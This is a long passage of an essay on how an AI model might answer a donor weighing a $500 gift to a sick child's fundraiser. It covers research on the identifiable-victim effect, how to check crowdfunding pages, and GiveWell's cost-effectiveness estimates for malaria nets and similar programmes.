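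The two replications and the reanalysis also share an author, Gilad Feldman. In a signed peer review of another team's study, Feldman disclosed these failed replications, described initially hoping to find a solid phenomenon, and asked the researchers to be more cautious about the effect. But other teams have also failed to find it. Moche and Västfjäll found no overall effect of identification in three studies with 1,508 people in different countries, and in a later study by Moche and colleagues, three adults attracted more help than one.

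The singularity effect, people's tendency to help one person more readily than a group, has somewhat more support. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people helped less as group size increased, though publication bias may have inflated that result too.

### Evidence from real donations

Crowdfunding data are the closest match to the user's situation. Meier (2025), in *The Compassion Fade Effect*, counted the people in the profile photographs of nearly 30,000 GoFundMe projects. Each additional person was associated with about 1% more donations and roughly $25 more in total, compared with an average total of about $3,500. Giving peaked at six people and then declined.

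This is the opposite of what singularity predicts, but Meier did not choose the photographs. A family of six may have more friends to ask than a parent with one child, and many people donate on GoFundMe because a friend sent them a link. Meier tried to allow for this with data on social-media shares and web traffic, but these give only a rough estimate. The results may also differ from those in the laboratory because visitors to GoFundMe can compare requests. In earlier experiments, people favoured a single victim when they saw one request and larger groups when they compared several. Our user has only one page in front of her, so the laboratory result for a single request may apply better to her.

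The effect of such an appeal may also depend on who is giving. *Do people donate more when they perceive a single beneficiary*, a field experiment, compared appeals for one beneficiary with appeals for many, without changing how the money would be used. Volunteers gave more when the appeal was for one beneficiary, as the identifiable-victim effect predicts, but people who had benefited from volunteers' work gave more when it was for many.

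Some newer evidence supports the finding that statistics weaken a story. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives*, Lee-Robbins and Adar (2026) showed people videos about a humanitarian crisis and let them donate money. Some videos had photographs and stories of individuals, some had charts, and some had both. The stories raised the most money and the mixed version raised the least, although designers often combine the two hoping to get the benefits of each. The experiment compared whole styles of presentation, so it isn't a direct test of identification, but it suggests that adding figures to a moving story can lower real donations.

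### Why an assistant should not diagnose bias

Warning the user about the effect is a poor reply whether or not the effect is real. If Small and colleagues are right, the warning might halve her gift to the child and send nothing extra to anyone else. If the replications are right, the assistant would be giving her a false account of how people behave.

An assistant could learn little about this user even from a large and reliable average. She may know the family, or have had a child in the same hospital. She may give to a malaria charity every month and want to do something different today. An assistant that calls her biased is guessing, because her question includes none of this information.

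Small and colleagues observe that there is no correct amount to give to someone in need, so the gap between $2.83 and $1.17 could mean that people gave Rokia too much or that they gave the others too little. The researchers also suggest that appeals about one person may be a "second best". The money might save more lives elsewhere, but many donors might give nothing if they had no one in particular to respond to.

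However, an assistant shouldn't hide relevant facts to protect the donation, because that would be a form of steering. A donor who learns something important about a fundraiser and decides not to give has made a better decision, and she still has her $500 to give elsewhere. The experiments can't show whether participants who kept their $5 gave it to someone else the following week.

The kind of fact an assistant gives matters. The statistics in the Rokia study showed how many people were hungry or had fled their homes, but not what $5 would do for any of them. An assistant that answers a question about one child with figures on global child mortality also leaves out what a gift would do. The user learns that the world's problems are enormous, which she probably knew, and may feel that her gift is pointless.

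*Causal reasoning and donation intention* (2026) found that people were more willing to donate when they received evidence about why a recipient was in difficulty than when they received none, and that stronger evidence had a larger effect. Evidence of how the cause had led to the hardship increased willingness more than evidence that the two tended to occur together. The two studies had 519 participants in total and measured stated intentions, not actual donations, but they give some reason to think that facts about the case itself are less discouraging than facts about the scale of suffering elsewhere.

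Trying to change how the user feels is also unlikely to go well. *Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (2025) states its main finding in its title. In one study, participants completed a short exercise, read four testimonies from Syrian refugees and decided whether to donate to an organisation that helps migrants. An assistant that tries to increase a user's sympathy in a few lines of text may reduce it instead.

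### How to reply

The assistant should start by acknowledging the user's concern in a sentence or so. If she has read about a sick child and wants to help, that impulse doesn't need correcting. The assistant should leave out praise for the child's courage and any pressure to hurry, particularly since some models also seem to be biased toward individual stories.

The assistant should then separate the story's evidence of need from its evidence of how the money would be used. Readers easily treat a moving page as evidence of what a donation would do, when it may be strong evidence only of need.

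| On the page | What it suggests about need | What it leaves open about the money |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph and diagnosis | A child is ill, if the page is genuine | Which treatment the money would pay for, and how well it works |
| The parent's account of the bills | The family can't cover the cost | Whether an insurer, the hospital or a charity would pay some of it |
| The progress bar | How much is still missing | What happens if the appeal falls short or raises too much |

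The assistant need only raise one or two open points, preferably ones she could settle by writing to the organiser. It can also offer to help check that the fundraiser is genuine.

Finally, the assistant should ask what she wants to achieve, unless she has already said. She may want to help this child, or the page may have made her want to help sick children in general. The assistant can't tell which from a pasted page, and the answer changes where her $500 would go.

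A bad reply might read: "Appeals like this take advantage of the identifiable-victim effect. Research shows that we give more to one child with a photograph than to millions of children in greater need, so try to set your emotions aside. Millions of children die every year from causes we know how to prevent." This reply presents a disputed finding as fact and applies it to someone the assistant knows almost nothing about. She asked whether to give to this page, but the reply contains no information about it, and the figure at the end is about the size of a different problem.

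A better reply would be: "It makes sense that you want to help. If the page is accurate, this girl needs treatment her parents can't afford. I can't tell whether the money goes to the hospital or to the person who set up the page, or what happens to it if the appeal doesn't reach its target, but I can help you find out. Do you want to help this girl in particular, or did reading about her make you want to help sick children more widely? Both are good reasons to give, but I'd suggest different next steps for each."

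If she answers that she wants to help this girl, the assistant should help her check the page and make the gift, without returning to the question. If she wants to help sick children more widely, the assistant can suggest other options. If she doesn't know, the assistant could ask what she would do with the $500 if the family reached its target tonight without her. If she would look for another sick child, her aim is broader than if she would send the family a card, and she can give either answer without having to defend her feelings.

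The assistant should be careful about showing her a second fundraiser alongside the first before she has answered, because the comparison can change her choice. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* reports an experiment in which people allocated money from a £100 lottery prize. Those who saw a single charity gave it about £51 if it was close to its fundraising goal and £56 if it was far away. Those who saw both charities together gave £35 to the one near its goal and £65 to the other. Our user's page also has a progress bar. If she sees another appeal with a much emptier bar, she may switch just because of the bar, so the assistant should tell her why it chose the second appeal and what the bars don't show.

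People in these experiments read letters, filled in surveys or watched videos. None of them talked to an assistant, and a question in a conversation may affect people differently from a printed lesson. Even a gentle question might lead some users to give less, as the arithmetic problems apparently did. Developers could test this by comparing replies with and without the question, recording both how much users gave and whether they later felt they had made the choice they wanted.

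## Checking crowdfunding pages and viral campaigns

If the user says she wants to help this particular girl, the assistant can then look at whether the page is genuine and where the $500 would go. Research on crowdfunding shows that a page's success depends heavily on whom the family knows. Its popularity is therefore little evidence that someone has checked it or that the need is especially great, though donors may assume either.

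### How a fundraiser spreads

The organiser of a personal fundraiser is often not the person in need. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute's *What Does It Take to Recover?* examines 1,253 GoFundMe pages for households in Altadena, California, after the Eaton Fire of January 2025. Relatives had created 49% of the pages, and family friends or other community members another 32%.

The vast majority of crowdfunding pages circulate only among the organiser's friends and acquaintances, according to the University of Washington's *Research Reveals the Failure of Crowdfunding as a Social Safety Net* (2021). Friends tend to have similar incomes, so a family that can't pay its bills is often asking people who have little to spare.

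A campaign's first few gifts make further gifts more likely. In one experiment, a team led by Arnout van de Rijt took 200 new, unfunded Kickstarter projects and gave money to 100 of them. People who got this kind of early help were about twice as likely to receive more, SUNY reports. Doubling the initial gift did not double the later success, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014). Liu, Gao and Rao (2024) found that organisers who donate to their own campaigns are significantly more likely to succeed, so the first gift on a page may be the organiser's own.

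Later visitors to a crowdfunding page see what others have given. In a field experiment with 24,070 people, *Follow the crowd* found that this kind of information increased the average donation by 17% but did not persuade more people to donate. A page therefore still needs new visitors, and a few pages get them from the platform or the press. University of Washington (2021) explains that GoFundMe promotes campaigns that involve well-known people or are growing quickly, so pages already doing well reach more strangers. Journalists also favour compelling individual cases, and *The ethics of crowdfunding in paediatric neurology* warns that their coverage can draw many donors to a single child.

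If our user has no connection to the family, she probably saw the page because it had already spread further than most. That makes it more likely than the average page to reach its fundraising goal without her donation.

### Who gets funded

Nora Kenworthy and Mark Igra of the University of Washington carried out one of the first large studies of medical crowdfunding in the United States. They collected data on more than 437,000 campaigns on GoFundMe, which has most of the American market, and compared the results with census figures. Medical Xpress' *For the uninsured, crowdfunding provides little help in paying for health care* (2022) gives their main findings. They had also studied appeals from the first months of the pandemic, which did even worse.

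| GoFundMe campaigns | Number | Raised nothing | Met their goal | Median raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 2016–2020 | 437,596 | 16% | under 12% | just under $2,000 |
| Pandemic, January–July 2020 | about 164,000 | 43% | under 10% | $65 |
| Eaton Fire households, to June 2026 | 1,237 | not reported | about 10% | $19,100 |

The Eaton Fire pages raised far more, probably because the researchers found them in directories that community groups had set up to help displaced Black, Latino and Filipino families after a disaster that made news around the world. Success rates vary with the sample in other studies too. In *The Effects of Moral Framing on Online Fundraising Outcomes* (2025), about 22% of 14,088 GoFundMe campaigns reached their goals.

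The medical figures probably overstate crowdfunding's success. In 2020, 33.8% of medical campaigns had raised nothing, compared with 0% to 4% in each earlier year. Kenworthy and Igra doubt that the pandemic alone explains the jump. They think organisers or moderators remove unfunded pages after about a year, so many earlier failures had disappeared before anyone could count them.

Campaigns also did better in richer places. In 2020, people in areas in the highest income bracket started just under 18% of medical campaigns and received more than a quarter of the money. People in areas in the lowest bracket started 20% and received 12%. The average campaign in the richest areas therefore raised more than twice as much as one in the poorest. Mississippi has a higher share of people with medical debt than any other state, and its campaigns raised the least. The pandemic money was even more concentrated,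 with the top 1% of campaigns receiving nearly a quarter of it.

Differences in illness don't explain this gap. Doerstling, Engelhard and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Medical Conditions and Area Deprivation on Fundraising Success*, used software to identify the diseases mentioned in 89,645 medical campaigns. After they adjusted for disease, starting year and the amount requested, campaigns from the least deprived quarter of counties raised 48% more than those from the most deprived quarter. Campaigns in the better-off counties mostly attracted more donations rather than larger ones, which fits the idea that networks matter. The amount raised also varied by illness, with campaigns that mentioned cancer raising about 25% more than those that didn't, and campaigns that mentioned a mental health disorder raising 8% less.

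Kenworthy and Igra found more campaigns in low-income and under-insured communities, but Doerstling and colleagues found that the most deprived counties had 6.7% of the population and only 3.8% of the campaigns. Their measure of deprivation included internet access, which may account for part of the difference.

County-level figures can't show whether richer individuals raise more. Research on the Marshall Fire, which destroyed more than 1,000 homes in Colorado in 2021, offers better evidence because the researchers matched campaigns with credit records. University of Colorado Boulder's *Crowdfunding after the Marshall fire overwhelmingly helped wealthy households* (2024) reports that people with incomes above $150,000 received 28% more than those with incomes below $75,000. The Intercept (2025) reports a similar gap of 25% between slightly different income groups. The university gives the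 number of campaigns as 975 and The Colorado Sun (2025) gives it as 475, apparently because the lower count excludes renters and people with only smoke damage.

Wealthier survivors more often had a friend set up the page for them. They may also have lost more expensive houses, so part of the gap in donations could reflect larger losses. But people who donated to several campaigns tended to give more to the wealthier households, and the researchers could not explain why.

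An assistant should not treat the amount a fundraiser has raised as a measure of need. If a user asks for a fundraiser to support and the assistant picks pages that have already raised a lot, it will tend to send the user's money to families with better-off friends.

### The case for crowdfunding

Crowdfunded money can reach people sooner than money from institutions. Within a few weeks of the Marshall Fire, GoFundMe campaigns had raised $23 million, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency had issued about $2 million in grants. Mortgage lenders hold insurance money and release it only as building costs arise, so owners often have to pay architects themselves at first. Households that received at least $30,000 through GoFundMe began rebuilding four to eight months earlier than those that received less, although the households that received more were probably richer to begin with.

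Recipients can also spend the money on whatever they need. After the 2025 Los Angeles fires, the Milken Institute (2025) argued that survivors still needed direct, flexible cash and named GoFundMe as one platform that could provide it. GoFundMe reports in *LA wildfires, one year later* that donors gave more than $265 million for those fires. In China, medical crowdfunding has raised over 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) since around 2014. *Trust-Building Strategies of Fundraising Consultants in Chinese Medical Crowdfunding Platforms* notes that this is nearly as much as the central government allocated to medical assistance from 2018 to 2021.

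Donors who know the recipient have a further advantage over strangers who find the page on social media, because they know more about the need and can see later whether the money helped. A neighbour may know, for example, that a father has stopped working to sit with his daughter in hospital, and that lost income is something no insurer covers and few charities would learn about.

### The Ice Bucket Challenge

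A viral campaign can also raise money for an established charity. In summer 2014, people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads and challenged friends to do the same or donate to fight ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The ALS Association, an American charity, received about $115 million in roughly eight weeks.

The Association committed about $77 million of this to research, $23 million to services for patients and $10 million to education. Most of the rest covered fundraising and payment fees. Some of the research money supported an international project that helped link the gene NEK1 to ALS in 2016. The Association also put $2.2 million into developing a drug, AMX0035, which American regulators approved in 2022. The manufacturer withdrew it in 2024 after a larger trial found no benefit. Medical research often fails, so the trial result doesn't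 make the grant a mistake, but neither the $115 million nor the drug's early approval measures how much patients gained.

Critics also asked whether the challenge took money from other causes. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, argued in 2014 that it probably did. Based on his own organisation's fundraising, he estimated that about half of what a campaign raises would have gone to charity anyway. Those donors were already interested in effective giving, so the estimate may not apply to people who gave $20 because a friend had nominated them.

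Studies of other sudden appeals are more encouraging. *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?* (Deryugina and Marx, 2021) used American tax data to examine giving after deadly tornadoes. Donations rose in areas more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, and charities based in those areas did not lose money as a result. *Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2022) found that major disaster appeals in Britain increased total giving and changed the timing of gifts to other charities. Neither study covers the Ice Bucket Challenge, and a disaster creates a new need, while ALS already existed. Still, an assistant has no good grounds for telling a user that her gift to a viral campaign will take money from another charity. It would help her more by finding out whether the charity has published a plan for spending the sudden income.

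### What an assistant can check

For a personal page, the assistant can start by checking that the page names the organiser and the beneficiary and explains how they know each other. A local news story or a notice from a school or congregation may confirm the connection. Popular campaigns need this check too. *$745K returned to donors* (Marocco, 2026) reports that GoFundMe refunded more than $745,000 in September 2026 from a viral campaign for an elderly man in Texas. The organiser had posed as a stranger but was his daughter.

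Even a careful search often doesn't reveal who is behind a page. The UCLA researchers had access to property records but still left out 261 Eaton Fire campaigns, about one in six of those they tried to check, because they couldn't verify the recipient's identity or address. Many of those families were presumably genuine, so an assistant shouldn't treat a lack of confirmation as evidence of fraud.

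Next, the assistant should find out who can withdraw the money. On GoFundMe this may be the organiser or a beneficiary the organiser has added, and a hospital rarely receives the money directly. The page for Marshall Together, a fund for the Los Angeles fires, for example, names GoFundMe.org as the registered charity that will distribute donations and gives its tax number. It also says that GoFundMe.org decides who receives grants, so a donor who wants to help a particular family would need a different page.

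A page's progress bar is a poor guide to how much a family still needs. Organisers choose the goal themselves, sometimes before they know the full cost, and the bar doesn't count help the family gets elsewhere. GoFundMe pays out whatever a page raises, even if it misses the goal, which matters most for very expensive treatments. *The ethics of crowdfunding in paediatric neurology* reports that in May 2021 only 33 of 171 pages for one gene therapy had passed half their target. The drug, given to young children with a muscle-wasting disease, had an American list price of about $2.1 million. A donor to a page like that should ask what the family will do with the money if they can't buy the treatment.

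GoFundMe promises refunds for up to a year if it finds that someone has misused a campaign. The promise doesn't cover cases where a treatment fails or a family needs less than it expected. American donors can't take a tax deduction for a gift to an individual. If a personal page advertises one, the assistant should ask which registered charity receives the money.

Stronger warning signs include a photograph that appears elsewhere under another name, a diagnosis or hospital that changes between updates, and a request to pay outside the platform by bank transfer, gift card or cryptocurrency. If it has the tools, the assistant can search for the image and compare the updates. It should advise against paying outside the platform even when the rest of the page looks legitimate, because the refund promise would not apply.

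AI-written text is a much weaker sign of dishonesty. GoFundMe offers organisers AI help with campaign titles, and a parent with a child in hospital has good reason to accept help with the rest. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Unlock Crowdfunding Success for Small Businesses* (2024) had ChatGPT revise GoFundMe appeals, including a sample of 1,000 that had originally expressed no gratitude, and estimated how the changes affected the chance of funding. Donors can therefore learn little about an organiser from polished prose or warm thanks, and clumsy writing is not a sign of dishonesty.

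A generated photograph of a supposedly real child would be more serious, because it would be false evidence that the child exists. Assistants can't reliably recognise such images by looking at them, and some families use a drawing or an altered picture to protect a child's privacy. The assistant can point out anything that looks odd and suggest asking the organiser about it, but it shouldn't say that a photograph is fake.

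### Pages in a charity's name

Users will also ask about GoFundMe pages for charities, where the charity named at the top may not receive the money. In October 2025, GoFundMe created donation pages for 1.4 million American nonprofits without asking them first. The following March, state Attorneys General (2026) and other charity regulators from 21 states wrote to the company to demand proof that it had removed the pages.

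The regulators complained that some pages did not make clear that donations went to the sponsor of a donor-advised fund. The sponsor is a charity that legally owns the money and passes it on to other charities, usually following the donor's suggestion. A donor might therefore think she had given to her local food bank when her money had gone to an intermediary, which might send it late or not at all. Relying partly on press reports, the regulators also said that some pages had wrong names or logos, and that GoFundMe may have added a default tip for itself of about 16.5%, or $82.50 on a $500 gift.

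GoFundMe said it had taken the pages down months before the letter, according to Oakland Voices' *States scrutinize GoFundMe over unauthorized donation pages*. The Alaska Department of Law's *Attorney General Stephen Cox Sues FinTech Companies for Impersonating Alaska Nonprofits' Identities* (2026) announced lawsuits against GoFundMe and five other platforms, including PayPal and the evaluator Charity Navigator. Alaska alleges that all six created pages for charities without their consent.

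The regulators were also concerned that GoFundMe's pages had appeared above charities' own in search results. An assistant that searches the web could easily pick up the wrong link. It should use the donation link on the charity's own website. If the user has already found a page elsewhere, the assistant should tell her who legally receives the money and remind her to check the tip before she pays.

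### Checking the page for the sick child

In the $500 example, the assistant can run these checks on the girl's page. It should first ask whether the user knows the family or someone who does, since the user could learn more from a phone call to a mutual friend than from an hour of searching.

The assistant can then offer to draft a short message to the organiser, such as "I'd like to give towards your daughter's treatment. Will the money come to you or go to the hospital? Has the hospital or your insurer agreed to pay any of the cost? If the page doesn't reach its goal, what will you use the donations for?" An honest parent can answer these questions briefly without sending medical records to a stranger.

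The assistant won't be able to check several important facts. A hospital won't confirm a child's diagnosis to a donor or an AI assistant. The assistant also can't see the family's bills or bank account, follow the money after someone withdraws it, or know whether another donor is about to cover the whole amount. A convincing reply from the organiser doesn't verify any of these facts, because a skilled fraudster could write one too.

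The assistant should therefore describe the results of its checks without vouching for the page. It can say "I found no warning signs, and a local paper has reported on the family, but I can't confirm the diagnosis or how they will spend the money", but it shouldn't say "This fundraiser is legitimate", because its checks can't establish that, even if it later proves true. If the organiser doesn't reply, she may be busy caring for her daughter. The user can wait a few days, give part of the $500 now, or ask about paying towards the hospital bill directly.

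## Estimating what a donation achieves

If the user wants to help sick children in general, she may ask what her $500 would do if she gave it somewhere other than the girl's page. For a few kinds of programme, mostly in global health, an assistant can give her an estimate and show how it was calculated. The arithmetic is simple, but several of the inputs are rough estimates, and comparing a life saved with a higher income requires a moral judgement that studies can't settle.

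### The cost of averting a death

For a programme that protects people from a disease, the formula is:

**Cost per death averted = cost of protecting one person ÷ (risk of death without protection × proportional reduction in that risk)**

The cost and the risk have to cover the same period. Suppose it costs $10 to protect a child for a year, one unprotected child in 100 would die that year, and protection halves the risk. Protecting 200 children then costs $2,000 and averts one death.

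Nets treated with insecticide are the best-known real case. They hang over beds at night and repel or kill the mosquitoes that carry malaria. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) gives these inputs for Uganda:

| Input | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Cost of buying and delivering one net | $4.25 |
| Share of delivered nets that people use | 63% |
| People sleeping under each net in use | 1.8 |
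| Share of the population under five | 17% |
| Years of protection from each net | 2 |
| Young child's yearly risk of death from malaria and associated causes, without a net | 0.64% |
| Reduction in that risk from a net | 51% |

Multiplying the second, third and fourth inputs gives about 0.19 young children covered per net, so it takes roughly five nets, or $22, to cover one more child. Since the nets last two years, covering a child costs about $11 per year. Among 10,000 children without nets, 64 would die in a year. Nets would prevent about 33 of those deaths at a cost of about $111,000, or roughly $3,400 per death averted.

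GiveWell's final estimate for Uganda is about $5,000. The biggest reason for the difference is that other funders might have paid for some of the nets anyway. GiveWell reduces the estimated benefit by 32% to account for this, which alone would raise $3,400 to $5,000.

Costs vary between countries, so GiveWell also publishes averages for the four charities it recommends most confidently. The latest, in a guide by GiveWell (2021) that it updated in November 2025, cover grants from 2022 to 2024:

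| Programme and charity | Cost of the immediate result | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets (Against Malaria Foundation) | $6 per net | $5,500 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine (Malaria Consortium) | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
| Payments to encourage vaccination (New Incentives) | $146 per additional infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Vitamin A supplements (Helen Keller Intl) | $2 per child | $3,500 |

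At $5,500 per life, $500 averts one-eleventh of a death on average. Eleven donations of $500 would together avert about one death, though nobody would know which child had survived because of them. Each $500 pays for about 80 nets.

Confusing the cost of delivering a net with the cost of saving a life leads to claims that are far too optimistic. GiveWell (2017) quotes an account of the charity Nothing But Nets, whose literature said that a $10 net can save a life, so that $100 saves ten. But most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it, and on GiveWell's current figures it takes about 900 nets to save one life.

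### How far the answer moves

GiveWell publishes a range for each uncertain input, running from the 25th to the 75th percentile of what its staff think plausible. For Uganda, the yearly risk of death runs from 0.3% to 0.9% and the protection from 1.5 to 2.3 years. Putting those values into the formula, and leaving the other inputs alone, gives these costs per death averted before any discount for other funders:

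| Yearly risk of death | Net lasts 1.5 years | 2 years | 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $9,700 | $7,200 | $6,300 |
| 0.64% | $4,500 | $3,400 | $3,000 |
| 0.9% | $3,200 | $2,400 | $2,100 |

A gift of $500 would therefore avert between about one-nineteenth and about a quarter of a death. The true figure could also fall outside this span, because each range in the table covers only half of the probability.

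The risk of death matters most here, and it varies widely by place. GiveWell puts it at 0.88% a year in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and 0.25% in Zambia, so an equally cheap and durable net would avert more than three times as many deaths in the DRC. Both countries have poor records of why children die. For Uganda, GiveWell uses a modelled figure for malaria deaths and assumes that malaria indirectly causes another 0.75 deaths for each of those deaths. Without that assumption, the $3,400 estimate would rise to about $5,900.

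### What one more donation changes

The user needs to know the marginal effect of her $500, meaning the difference one further donation makes, rather than the average effect of all the money a programme spends. GiveWell illustrates this with a charity that could spend $1 million on nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and then $2 million in areas with less malaria, at $8,000 per life. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million is raised pays $8,000.

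Room for more funding is the amount a charity could still spend without its results per dollar falling much. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight* puts the Against Malaria Foundation's shortfall for its 2026 distributions at about $200 million, so another $500 would not use up its best opportunities. A small charity that has just had a viral campaign may have little room left.

Donations can also displace other money. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the DRC. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation — ITN Campaigns in DRC in 2027-2029 (May 2026)* (2026), the grant will buy 92 million nets but increase the number that reach people by only about 46 million. Without the grant, the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, would have spent about $115 million buying and delivering some nets. It now expects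 to spend that sum on delivery alone. Dividing the grant by 92 million gives $3 per net, but getting one more net to a household costs about $6.

The same thing can happen with small gifts. If the user gives $50 to one of GiveWell's recommended charities, GiveWell may direct $50 less of its own money there and fund another charity instead. Her donation still does good, but possibly in a different country than she intended.

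The effect of one more gift is especially hard to judge on a crowdfunding page, because the user usually can't tell whether other donors would have given the money anyway. If a hospital will treat a girl only once her family has the full sum, and nobody else would give the last $500, the user's gift could decide whether she gets treatment. If others would have given that $500, the user's gift may instead pay for the family's rent, or for something they don't urgently need.

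### Weak evidence and moral weights

Evaluators discount a benefit when the evidence for it is weak. The evidence that nets prevent malaria is strong, and GiveWell relies mainly on a review of 23 randomised trials. It lowers its estimate of the effect where mosquitoes have become resistant to insecticide. The evidence that children who avoid malaria earn more as adults is much weaker. It comes from two studies of past campaigns to eradicate the disease, so GiveWell cuts the estimated gain by 70%. Even after that cut, higher incomes make up 32% of the benefits it counts in Uganda, so someone who gave the income studies no credit would score the programme about a third lower.

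Combining income gains and lives saved in one estimate requires moral weights, which are numbers for how much one good outcome is worth relative to another. GiveWell (2025) assigns 1 unit to doubling one person's consumption for a year. On that scale, preventing a death is worth 134 units for a five-year-old, 84 for a newborn, 86 for a forty-year-old and 12 for a person over 80. Sparing someone a lifetime with clubfoot, a treatable deformity, is worth 30. If treating five children for clubfoot cost the same as preventing one five-year-old's death, the clubfoot treatment would score slightly higher, at 150 units to 134, though many thoughtful donors would choose to prevent the death.

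GiveWell's benchmark for comparing programmes is the good done by giving cash to someone living on about $2.15 a day. Doubling that person's consumption for a year counts as one unit of good and costs roughly $330, so $500 in cash produces about 1.5 units. Spending $500 on nets averts one-eleventh of a death, which is worth about 11.5 units if the child is between one and four. Counting only deaths averted, the nets do nearly eight times as much good as the cash. A donor would prefer the cash only if they valued the child's life at less than about 17 units.

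That comparison counts only the recipient's own consumption. GiveWell now estimates that the main programme of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is three to four times as good as the benchmark. A donor who cares most about people being able to choose for themselves could reasonably prefer the cash programme to nets without miscalculating.

The weights have changed a good deal. In early 2019 GiveWell took them mainly from its staff, who valued preventing a child's death at 48 units and an adult's at 85. After a survey of people in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, it set both at 100, then adjusted them by age using the views of about 70 of its largest donors. GiveWell says it is still dissatisfied with the result. Other funders have also changed their weights. Open Philanthropy, for example, once doubled the value it placed on health relative to income in poor countries.

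### Overhead ratios

Donors often ask what share of a charity's budget goes on overhead, meaning administration and fundraising. That share doesn't measure whether the spending works.

Suppose one charity spends 5% of its budget on overhead, and its programme averts a death for every $47,500 of programme spending. Another spends 20% on overhead and averts a death for every $4,000 of programme spending. Counting overhead, the first charity needs $50,000 to avert a death and the second needs $5,000. A donor who chose the charity with the lower overhead would avert a tenth as many deaths.

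A proper cost-effectiveness estimate already includes overhead, because it divides results by the full cost. Marking a charity down for its overhead would count the same expense twice. Some spending that looks dispensable also makes the estimate possible. The DRC grant includes about $9 million, or 3% of the total, for surveys of whether nets reach households and stay usable. Without those surveys, everyone would have to guess what the rest of the grant achieved.

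Very high fundraising costs can still be a warning sign of waste or self-dealing, which matters when a user asks whether a charity is well run.

### What the aid cuts changed

Governments pay for much of the health system that these programmes depend on. OECD (2026) reports that official aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. Some estimates of how much good a private donation does have risen and others have fallen, so the fall in aid does not necessarily mean that each donation now does far more good.

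GiveWell's *June 2025 Updates* (2025) forecast that the United States might halve its funding for global health, and that about $1.5 billion of the worldwide cuts would fall on programmes at least 20 times as cost-effective as the benchmark. By December the outlook had improved for the programmes GiveWell knows best. Teryn Maddox, its director of research, said in a podcast by GiveWell (2025) that the US had restored most funding for life-saving programmes that year, though family planning had suffered much deeper cuts. Maddox also thought that only 5% to 10% of American aid spending would have met GiveWell's standard even if officials had chosen perfectly. GiveWell says that about $53 million of the $418 million it approved in its 2025 grant year was a direct response to the cuts.

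A grant for delivering nets in Ituri, a province of the DRC, shows how the cuts affected one estimate. In December 2024, GiveWell had rated the campaign at 19 times its benchmark. With the Global Fund short of money, another funder was less likely to pay, so GiveWell (2026) reduced its discount for that possibility from 15% to 5%. That change alone would have raised the rating, but GiveWell also allowed for more nets going missing in an insecure province and for fewer people using them, and the rating fell to 16. The estimated cost per life saved was $3,700. In February 2026, the Global Fund's team said it might be able to keep its original commitments in the DRC, so part of the reasoning may have been out of date when GiveWell published it in July.

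The cuts also made estimates harder to produce. The American HIV programme PEPFAR used to release data every quarter, but as of December 2025 it had published none for that year. GiveWell's *Growing Needs, Shrinking Aid* (2025) reports that researchers did not know which patients had lost care, which grants another funder would replace, or whether the supply chains their programmes rely on would keep working. Some requests for malaria supplies needed an answer within a week. GiveWell responded by comparing several simple models instead of building a single detailed one, and by accepting more uncertainty.

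Private funding then increased. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that the funder would give nearly six times what it had first committed for the year. GiveWell had already lowered the minimum rating it will fund from 8 times the benchmark to 6, and Coefficient Giving expects the marginal dollar to achieve less than in the past couple of years. If an assistant told a donor that the aid cuts make her gift worth more than ever, it would be making a plausible claim that the funders' own figures don't support.

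### Which causes have comparable numbers

The best estimates of what a donation achieves are for programmes that deliver a known treatment to many people. For other kinds of charity, researchers can often count something, but they may not be able to convert it into the same units.

| Cause | What researchers can count | What a comparison with nets would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination, vitamin A, malaria medicine | Deaths averted | Similar methods and dates |
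| Cash transfers | Increases in consumption | A weight for income against life |
| Surgery and psychotherapy | Disability or life satisfaction | A weight for suffering against life |
| Health systems, policy work, research | Activities and some early results | The chance of lasting change, and who caused it |
| Climate | Tonnes of emissions avoided | The harm from each tonne, and to whom |
| Animal welfare | Animals spared certain conditions | How much an animal's suffering matters beside a person's |
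| The arts | Audiences and artists supported | A common measure of value, which nobody has |

Some evaluators try to make the common scale cover more kinds of benefit. Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020) proposed measuring all benefits in wellbeing-adjusted life-years, which are based on people's own reports of how their lives are going. Founders Pledge's *Our approach to moral weights* uses one-point changes in life satisfaction alongside health and income. In 2023, GiveWell tried the wellbeing method on StrongMinds, a psychotherapy charity, and still found StrongMinds less cost-effective than GiveWell's top charities. However, GiveWell says that adopting the method throughout its work could change its moral weights.

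Comparing charities within a cause may not require any contested value judgments. For example, two charities that both distribute mosquito nets differ only in cost and delivery. Comparing a net charity with a theatre depends almost entirely on values, so an assistant that gives a ratio of their benefits has chosen those values without telling the user.

### Criticisms and replies

A common objection is that the method favours whatever researchers can measure. They can test nets by randomising which villages receive them, but they can't easily test a better ministry of health that way. A reader commenting on GiveWell's announcement of the DRC grant argued that tackling mosquito breeding grounds and people's habits would bring more lasting results than nets. GiveWell accepts part of this criticism. GiveWell researcher Meika Ball thinks improvements to health systems could be highly cost-effective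 if they last, and GiveWell has begun to fund them with less certainty than it expects for nets. However, all four of its top charities still deliver an item or a payment to individual families. An assistant that quotes only these charities' figures will reproduce the bias, even as GiveWell's wider funding moves away from it.

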